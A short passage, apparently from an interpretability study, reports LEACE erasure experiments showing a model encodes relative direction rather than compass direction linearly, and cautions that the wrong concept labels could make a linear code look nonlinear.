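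Erasing the eight compass directions with LEACE leaves accuracy almost unchanged, at 96% for the nonlinear probe and 95% for the model, because the average activations for those directions already coincide. Erasing the eight relative directions reduces both accuracies to about 13%, while removing a random subspace of the same size has no effect. The model therefore has a two-dimensional linear code for relative direction rather than compass direction.

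If we had not thought of the walker's heading, we could easily have reported a nonlinear encoding. With the compass labels, the linear probe would have performed at chance, the nonlinear probe would have been highly selective, linear edits would have failed and erasure would have had no effect.
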